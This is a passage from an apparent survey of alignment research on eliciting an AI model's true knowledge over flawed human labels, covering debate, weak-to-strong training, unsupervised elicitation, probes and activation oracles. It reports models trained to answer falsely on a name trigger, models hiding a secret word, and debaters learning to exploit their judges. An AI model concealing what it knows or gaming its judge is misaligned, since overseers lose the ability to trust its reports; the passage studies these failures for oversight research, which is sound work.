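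The result approximates what a person would believe after studying all of D, which might contain billions of examples. This goes beyond the ideal-inference answer, because Z\* can contain facts and ideas the person never had. People still judge whether those ideas are plausible and what follows from them. The network has to imitate people only on a random sample of the questions it will be used for, so its bias towards white pixels matters much less. It could still make errors too rare to appear in the sample.

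Barnes calls the proposal closer to a research programme than an algorithm, mainly because nobody knows what form Z should take. A text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long and hard to search for, though amplification or debate might help people use it. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. People are poor at judging the plausibility of even fairly simple claims, and Z could contain thousands of claims that affect one another.

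Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use the network's conclusions without following every calculation, and reject notes that make no sense. For example, if the part labelled "snow" can activate the part labelled "husky" without input from the parts for ears, tail or coat, the labels are probably wrong. But nobody knows which notes would let a person use everything a large network has learned.

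Christiano and colleagues' third counterexample, ontology mismatch, applies even if the search works perfectly. The best predictive model may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage but could not label anything except the footage.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover such code by ordinary science. Once they had it, they might need only a few years to match it to everyday objects, and the right match might be obvious when they saw it. But Christiano and colleagues could not describe how people would recognise it. Without such a description, a search for a rule that connects the new model to diamonds could again find a human simulator.

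### A quick process and a careful one

None of these strategies produces labels that only the translator can match. But better labels could still help if the translator takes fewer bits to describe than any other rule that matches them. Christiano's 2021 proposal to combine two labelling processes relies on this.

In the quick process, a person just answers the question. In the careful process, people first gather camera footage, computer records and answers from many others, and consult AI systems. Developers build a small dataset on which the quick process is right. They then build a larger one by adding cases where the careful process showed the quick one to be wrong, perhaps a tenth as many as are in the small dataset. Some of these added cases can be hypothetical, so developers can include blackmail or tampering without waiting for it to happen.

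The model again has two heads, and developers consider only world models in which the heads agree on the small dataset. The main head must also match the large dataset. In Christiano's invented figures, predicting the quick labels takes 1,000 bits, predicting the careful ones takes 2,000 and translating takes 10,000. If only one head translates, the agreement condition saves 10,000 bits.

| Main head | Other head | Bits in addition to the world model |
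|---|---|---|
| Translates | Predicts quick labels | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Translates | Predicts careful labels | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Translates | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts quick labels | At least 2,000 |
| Predicts quick labels | Any | Does not match the large dataset |

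The first pair is shortest by 1,000 bits, and its main head is the translator.

The calculation makes several assumptions besides the one that the translator never disagrees with a label. The small dataset must be rich enough to determine correct use of language, or the condition would save fewer than 10,000 bits. The quick and careful processes must also have a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, across possible world models, of agreeing on the small dataset. Otherwise the fifth pair in the table would save more than 1,000 bits, leaving a total of less than 2,000.

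The careful process must also be harder to predict than the quick one. Christiano was most hopeful about this when the careful process uses AI assistants, because a system can't easily contain models of other systems as large as itself. The main worry was that predicting the quick process might need equally complicated tricks.

The table also omits the rule from the first counterexample, a simulator that reasons perfectly within the human world model. This simulator would match every careful label that depends only on things people understand. Christiano acknowledged that pairs outside the comparison might do better, and the figures do not show that the simulator would be longer than the translator.

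### Debates before human judges

Experiments can show how far help improves people's judgements. In the ones below, researchers scored people against known answers, so the results bear on better reasoning and fuller information. They can't show what happens when an AI relies on something no human understands.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, received some form of help and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy,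 one copy argued for a statement the researchers had assigned, which might be true or false.

| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, tested on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Debate corrected some false beliefs about the world that people would have kept even if they had reasoned perfectly from them. Voting probably helped by averaging out individual errors. Letting groups talk for a few minutes after a debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

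These judges were still far from ideal. An individual who had read a debate did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The result on related questions was not significantly better than chance, so it is weak evidence that people had corrected the underlying belief.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate when judges with mainstream or sceptical views assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate led fewer people to abandon a correct belief than consultancy did. With debate, language models playing these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, while people reached 70.1%.

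Replacing people with AI judges does not always improve judgements. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, so the arguments reinforced the error. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was already capable enough.

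Debaters trained to win may also learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught debaters to exploit that judge. In other work they cite, debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than standard training on AI feedback did. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of debate and found misaligned incentives, although they had carefully designed the rewards to follow the theory.

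### Evidence or a verdict

An assistant can give a judge the relevant evidence or tell the judge what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of help. People had to mark 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

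Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when these people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence made them more accurate where the AI's verdict was right, and no less accurate where it was wrong. When the assistant also showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. As people got better at the task, evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

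People reviewing legal cases also followed some incorrect AI advice in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when one side doesn't respond. Without help, they did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes, and following correct advice prevented more errors than following incorrect advice caused.

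Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found less evidence that people can correct an AI. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The suggestions mostly saved people effort, for example by showing them what to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, some people accepted a wrong suggestion without checking it.

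Labels made with an AI's help would be more accurate on average, but many of the remaining errors would come from the AI. This is a poor result for training an honest answerer, because the labels that most need correcting are those where the AI's answer is wrong.

### More time and smaller questions

Extra time can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a version of GPT-4 was usually, but not always, correct and asked them to judge its answers. In one study, participants could check the answers online, and half also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The guidance brought no overall improvement.

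In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments also made no difference overall, but it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. It may counteract people's tendency to look for support for an answer they already expect, which is also part of the case for debate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. People may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer on the rest. That strategy works only while people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong, and it doesn't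 require them to spot the model's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues tested a simple method related to amplification. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, people answered those for which the model had low confidence, and the model combined the results. Accuracy was 25 points higher than with unaided answers to the whole question when the questions were about long texts, and 10 points higher when they required searching for facts. It was 41.7 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though that figure comes from only a handful of questions.

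Accuracy did not change on any of the three sets of questions about deception. The model had split up the subject matter of the conversations instead of the question people had to answer. For a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously.

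## Whether a model's own knowledge can override flawed labels

In the earlier example, a shadow misled 70% of judges on 200 of the 1,000 clips, and nothing in the labels showed whether the majority or the minority was right. But modern models usually learn to predict huge amounts of text or images before they are trained on labels. After this pretraining, a model may already represent cats and shadows separately, so the labels only have to indicate which one people are asking about.

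Flawed labels can still distinguish the truth from an unrelated concept. If one judge labels each of 1,000 clips, the correct answers match 780 of the labels, while an unrelated concept matches about half. But the rule "say what most people would say" matches 860, because it predicts a judge's answer 90% of the time on clear clips and 70% of the time on shadowed ones. The expected difference between this rule and the truth is fewer than two matches after 20 labels, so a model biased towards the truth could settle on it, but the difference grows to 80 after 1,000 labels.

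In 2021 Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether a model's answers reflect what it has learned. The experiment starts with a language model trained on a lot of English and French text but few translations. Developers then train it to answer questions in English about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of words, but not about tone. The model must have already learned something about tone, since tone helps it predict the next word. Bilingual speakers can then check its answers about tone.

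Christiano guessed that this training would not be enough, and suggested also rewarding answers about tone for sounding plausible. Someone who speaks no French can still reject a dictionary definition as a reply to "is the author angry or sad?" The model would then have to either tell the truth or bluff convincingly. His main worry was that success might not carry over to subjects that no human understands, because pretraining text contains many honest answers about French but few convincing bluffs.

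### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test of this kind at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model, or supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

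(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did no harm. In one test on photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, or about 42%.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family.

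| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students; about 25% with the smallest supervisor | Rewarding confidence: nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
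| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training on the conversations without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

Rewarding confidence means adding a term to the training objective that favours the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. This worked well on most of the language questions but did not help on every task. Results were worst on the preference task, which most closely resembles how developers train chatbots.

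The students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which could not happen if they had learned the correct answers. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

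### Which mistakes a student copies

To see why, Burns and colleagues changed the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping the number of mistakes the same. In one experiment, student and supervisor were both simple classifiers reading the internal states of the same model, and the supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce every mistake, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels, as expected, since random errors tend to average out.

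A more extreme test added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer, so that the student could easily copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

This result matters because human mistakes may be easy for a model to copy. Large models are pretrained on text full of human opinions and misconceptions, but they get no practice in predicting a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues name this as a major difference between their experiments and the real problem, and say it may make their results too optimistic. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) argues that people short of time tend to make systematic errors when judging complex text, because of failures of reasoning or social biases.

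Flattery is an example of how training rewards a model for copying such errors. If judges often prefer answers that agree with them, a model can match many labels simply by learning to agree. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes giving the model an explicit description of the evaluator during training, including the evaluator's flaws, and replacing it with a description of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. This resembles the error models discussed earlier, and someone still has to know the flaws to describe them.

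Theorists have since worked out when a student should beat its supervisor. One result, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) traces to Charikar and colleagues, is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a correction term. The simplest case uses squared errors and has a geometric explanation. Picture the rules the student can represent as a flat sheet, with the true rule somewhere on it and the supervisor's labels at a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the sheet directly below the labels. The labels, the student and the truth then form a right-angled triangle. If the supervisor's squared error is 25 and the misfit is 9, the student's squared error is 16.

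The student improves on its supervisor here because it can't represent the supervisor's mistakes. If it could fit every label, the misfit would be 0 and the inequality wouldn't guarantee any improvement. The argument also assumes that the student can represent the true rule, so disagreement with a supervisor isn't enough to show that the student is right. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that the harmful errors are those that fall within what both models represent. For a model that has learned to predict people, these probably include human misconceptions.

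A shortage of labels can also prevent copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student and a supervisor that can represent the same rules. With only m labels, the student can adjust its rule in only m independent directions, so it cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly. This protection weakens as developers collect more labels.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the method with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. According to the paper, a student that starts at 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor at 70% and end at 75% because each knows things the other doesn't. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one for a student, because the student may filter out one supervisor's errors and inherit another's.

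*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors and data that share a systematic bias, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. On the shadowed clips, this would help only if the student were less confident in the mistakes it had copied than in its correct answers.

### Searching for answers that fit together

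If labels bring in human mistakes, developers could try to do without them. True answers have a structure that a program can look for, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. In 2022 Burns and three colleagues used this in Contrast-Consistent Search. For each question, the method records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, once with "yes" added as the answer and once with "no". It then looks for a weighted sum of these activations that gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ with a low value of

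(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers have to settle that separately.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement, which they call mutual predictability. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others. For a set D of questions xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

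α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the rest of D) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. For example, suppose that the task is to judge which of two actions is more harmless. Logic requires that "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse get opposite labels, and likewise for writing correct code and cheating on its tests. Four labellings satisfy this. The model finds honesty and correct code the most predictable combination, because both fit its understanding of "harmless".

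There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the program starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

| Test | Contrast-Consistent Search | Mutual predictability | Training on supplied labels |
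|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA, questions about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Judging which answer is more helpful and harmless | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were the benchmarks' correct answers in the first two rows and ordinary human judgements in the third. The researchers doubted these results at first, so they repeated the work with files without labels, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code.

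They also tested the method on a task people do poorly, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, about the same as training on correct labels. They then trained a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model built without human labels. On average it matched a version trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model produced these scores, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standard more than correctness.

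The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and had the model choose the better poem. Its choices matched the preference no more often than chance, because nothing in the model connects mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

### Truth is not the only consistent thing

The main objection to these methods is that a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Someone who thinks there is a cat in the room will accept "there is a cat" and reject "there is no cat". A direction in the model's activations that represents what this person believes could therefore also give the two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Mutual predictability has the same weakness, because a model that understands someone's opinions can predict each of them from the rest. If human belief is more prominent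 in the model than truth, a search without labels may return a human simulator.

The result on TruthfulQA is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. The benchmark asks about things that many people get wrong, so a method that found what most people believe would have done badly. But better-informed people have corrected these misconceptions in writing, and the method could have scored just as well by finding what those people believe.

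Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether unsupervised elicitation methods still identify the truth when another feature competes with it. In one experiment, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points, whereas adding extra punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

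Another experiment used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method found it. When the prompt was about accuracy, the answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy, except with one technique that combined many probes.

Other conditions that are likely in practice also caused problems. Developers looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method trained on them ranked a malicious sequence above a harmless one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87%, but only 67% with a smaller model. On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, the methods' predictions were nearly as confident for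 the political judgements, which had no correct answer, as for the mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues tested a method that is related to the mutual-predictability search but takes less compute. They did not test the search itself or weak-to-strong training. None of their experiments directly compares truth with what people in general believe. The experiment with the agreeing character comes closest, and it shows that a model's representation of someone's opinion can lead these methods away from the truth, even in school mathematics.

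### Models trained to give wrong answers

A model may also keep a correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a mistaken rule when the name was "Bob", so the researchers knew which prompts could produce this mismatch. One such rule is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 of these models, from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

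They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on Alice's easy questions only. They tested whether the probes would give the correct answers to Bob's hard questions. A probe could fit the training data by tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in Alice's prompts.

Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 92% of the gap on the sentiment of reviews but only 40% on science questions. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*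 (2024) reproduced these experiments in recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training questions as the best probe. Developers could make this choice using only trusted examples.

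Two methods based on consistency, including Contrast-Consistent Search, each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. They recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on all the data, even though their supposed advantage is that they can also learn from unlabelled questions. Their one clear strength was that they rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers.

A separate detector, built without any examples of Bob, looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs and distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. Developers can use such a detector to identify answers they should distrust, though it can't supply the correct ones.

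These experiments show that a model can still represent the truth after being trained to give false answers. They are less informative about human belief, because no informed person thinks that sums should have the wrong first digit. A probe that tracked what such a person would say would therefore have passed the test as easily as one that tracked the truth. One of Bob's more human mistakes was to take the largest city in a region for its capital, but the models struggled to learn it, which left almost no gap to recover.

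### Asking about internal states in plain language

A probe answers one question, and people have to choose it in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. They inserted each activation vector v at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, by changing the oracle's own internal vector h to

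h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

so that what they added always had the same length as h. The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some it answered questions about hidden instructions, in some it classified text, and in others it predicted the words before or after those that produced the activations.

The researchers tested oracles on models that gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. On instructions hidden in code, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. In another test, models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle saw only the activations produced by a person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves got more than 80% right when asked directly.

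Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and give no sign of doubt. Asking an oracle how confident it is may not help, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence reveals little about whether it is right. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had more success by asking repeatedly. On one secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left fewer than a fifth of the cases. Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words.

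An oracle that reads a model's activations may still act as a human simulator, by reconstructing the text the model was reading and then answering as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion. It is close to the indirect map c*, with the text in place of the camera footage. Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent it by splitting a model's written reasoning in two, giving the oracle activations from the first part and asking about the second. This raised the oracle's overall score from 0.24 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance, and other changes brought it to 0.44.

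The oracle also has to learn what "true" means. Karvonen's training data included statements labelled true or false, which teach the oracle only about facts the labellers knew. A direct translator and a human simulator would fit those labels equally well. Friedl and colleagues' theorems cover only feedback on behaviour, but the same ambiguity can arise when the answerer reads internal states, unless something about the states or the training favours one interpretation.

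### From known answers to unknown ones

These results are relevant to questions nobody can check, even though researchers could score all these methods only because they knew the answers. In the blog experiment, the annotators were wrong 40% of the time and the method still found what they had missed. In the photograph experiment, the student had never seen a category label in pretraining, so it couldn't have been repeating people's answers. Both results are evidence against the idea that a model can never do better than its judges.

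But someone knew the answer in each case, so the truth and the best-informed human belief were the same. Such a test can show that a method has not settled on a popular misconception or on one character's opinion, but not what the method would report about an attack on the camera that relies on a fact no human knows.

Failures on questions with known answers are easier to interpret. If one character's opinion can make a method get school mathematics wrong, developers have little reason to trust it where people all agree on a wrong answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because there would be no correct labels to reveal them.

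Researchers can get closer to the real case by withholding information they have from the training process. Mallen and colleagues describe work by Roger and colleagues (2023) in which models learn to predict several measurements of an outcome. The methods being tested learn only from cases where the measurements are accurate, and must then predict the outcome in cases where the measurements are wrong. This setup has the same structure as the camera problem, but the experimenters can still check the result.

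A method may also be useful before anyone can show that it tracks the truth. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than existing sources still adds information if it makes different mistakes. For example, if a probe indicates that a room is empty when every judge saw a cat there, someone can check the room.

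## Whether the idealised model is well defined and good enough

An ideal-inference answer is what a person would have said without their errors, so it depends on what counts as an error and on how much else about the person may change. Nobody can check this answer the way they can check for a cat by looking in a room, because the person never gave it.

### Different corrections, different answers

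Suppose the person watching the camera thinks there is a 95% chance that a cat is in the room and takes for granted that the feed is live. Several changes might improve these beliefs.

| Change to the person | Chance of a cat | Chance that the feed is live |
|---|---|---|
| More time, but they still overlook the base rate | 0.95 | 100% |
| Perfect inference from the same four histories | 0.89 | 100% |
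| Learning that a feed can be a loop, then perfect inference | 0.87 | 97% |
| Also learning what the AI knows about the flicker | 0.30 | 0.3% |

Extra time doesn't correct base-rate neglect, but perfect inference does. Neither perfect inference nor the new concept of a looped recording corrects the belief that the feed is live, but the information about the flicker does. "The person's answer without errors" could therefore mean 0.89, 0.87 or 0.30. Even the 0.89 depends on an assumption, because we can't distinguish a person's errors from their beliefs from behaviour alone.

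The ambiguity does little harm here because the question about the cat has a correct answer, so we can rank the corrections by how accurate they would make the person's answers over many such feeds.

### When there is no truth to aim at

People also judge what is good or worth doing. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the popular view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. That version might have full information, a vivid imagination, no biases or perfectly consistent preferences. For a factual question, we can choose whichever way of idealising people tends to get the right answer. But on this view of values, the output of the idealising procedure is what makes an answer right, so there is no independent answer to test the procedure against.

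Some corrections are still easy. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without consciousness. When Alfred learns this, he sees that his actions don't achieve what he wanted.

A harder case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. Their ideal version loses the altruism if it has read everything, but keeps it if it avoids whatever would manipulate it and the novel counts as manipulation. The person may call the book brainwashing before reading it and would call it an insight afterwards. The order of experiences could also matter, so two versions of the same person who eventually read all the same books might still end up with different values.

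Full information might also require a mind very unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to create intricate patterns of light but can't explain their appeal to him, and he would rather create a world of happy puppies. It may understand something precious that he doesn't, or its values may have become alien to his.

People could choose the idealisation procedure themselves, but someone with conflicting values may also be torn about how to resolve them, and may choose badly. Letting the idealised person choose is circular and, as Carlsmith argues, many bad procedures would win the approval of the person they produced. If a procedure brainwashed someone into wanting only paperclips, it could also leave them convinced that it had shown them the truth.

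One reply is that different procedures may converge if run for long enough, though nobody has shown that they would. Another is to tolerate some vagueness. Hardly any plausible idealised version of Carlsmith would want to torture cats or spend his resources on eating bricks, so these would be mistakes even if the versions disagreed about much else. This reply works well for ruling out terrible outcomes, but less well for a system that searches for the single best outcome, because the best outcome by one version's standards may be poor by another's.

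### Learning when any feedback may be wrong

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the researcher Abram Demski treats the lack of a trusted standard as something a learner must cope with. He starts from how children learn a language. They hear mistakes, adults sometimes correct them wrongly, and the rules of grammar have exceptions. No text, speaker or rulebook defines correct usage perfectly, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some people end up using the language better than their teachers.

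A system that learns like this must be able to conclude that a piece of feedback was wrong. One tool Demski considers is virtual evidence, which gives each piece of feedback a strength and never treats it as certain. Suppose a system thinks there is a 0.30 chance of a cat in a clip, and a judge says "cat". If judges are right 90% of the time, they say "cat" nine times as often when there is a cat as when there isn't. The odds of a cat therefore rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of 0.79.

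Demski also wants the system to be able to revise its interpretation of feedback. Suppose it learns that a shadow in the clip makes 70% of judges say "cat" when there is no cat, while 90% still say "cat" when there is one. The "cat" label is then only 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 times as likely if there is a cat as if there isn't, and it raises the probability of a cat from 0.30 to only 0.36.

The system has to learn about shadows from somewhere, and that source may be wrong too. Developers can write down what people value, have a system learn it, or have a system learn how to learn it. At each level, they need a measure of success, and they may choose a bad one. Demski proposes keeping every level open to correction and sharing lessons between levels. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful for learning about cats, judges and how to interpret judges. People should be able to criticise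 the system's reasoning as well as its answers.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* presents this as a way to recover from human mistakes, including systematic biases. But a system that can reinterpret everything people tell it might explain away their corrections. *Recursive Quantilizers II* acknowledges this tension. People must be able to correct a system that goes off course, but the system must also be able to reinterpret feedback completely. Demski's proposed design might allow both, but it is a theoretical sketch. *Learning Normativity* adds that such a system must start out interpreting simple feedback in a trustworthy way, because otherwise it could misread later lessons. If early lessons affect the result this much, the system depends on order in the same way as Carlsmith's idealised selves.

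### Why a learner may not represent the ideal

Even if the ideal is well defined, a learner may have little reason to represent it. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* illustrates this with trees. People recognise trees by some mental procedure that a good fake can fool. They are also trying to pick out what is really a tree, which we might define as whatever they would call a tree after studying biology for as long as they liked. That study might never reach a settled answer, or might take far too long. To predict what someone will say about a convincing papier-mâché tree, a learner needs the procedure that can be fooled, because the ideal gives the wrong prediction.

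This argument is strongest for a learner that predicts only people's first reactions. Someone may later touch the fake tree and change their mind, so a learner that predicts longer stretches of behaviour benefits from representing how people correct themselves. But it gains nothing from representing corrections that people never make.

More hopefully, the AI may need the concept for its own predictions about the world. Real trees grow and papier-mâché ones don't, so an AI that predicts what happens in a forest has a reason to distinguish them, whatever people say about them. Much of the post's remaining hope rests on this possibility, but the post also predicts that the concepts of more capable systems will differ more from human ones.

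The post also discusses Collin Burns's argument that the truth might be simple to specify. A list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, might be enough to distinguish the truth from what people believe. If a short list is enough, the truthful rule has a short description. But the network that carries out the rule could still be very complicated, and training might not find it.

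### What narrow questions need

Most of the problems with idealisation don't arise for a question such as whether the diamond is in the vault. In the online discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, which announced *Eliciting latent knowledge*, one reply says that no further deliberation is needed to decide what the answer should be. The answer is roughly what people would say if the sensors were working as intended. Any reasonable procedure that finds out where the diamond is will give the same answer, so we don't have to know what someone would believe after reading every book.

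According to the same reply, honest answers to narrow questions could also be used to reward AIs for keeping people in surroundings they understand. People could then think about harder questions there, even if the rest of the world was changing too fast for them to follow.

This reply is convincing for questions about cats and diamonds. "Are we free to think for ourselves?" is less clearly a narrow question, since people disagree about which influences are legitimate. A set of narrow questions may also leave out something nobody knows to ask about.

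### The tiny machines

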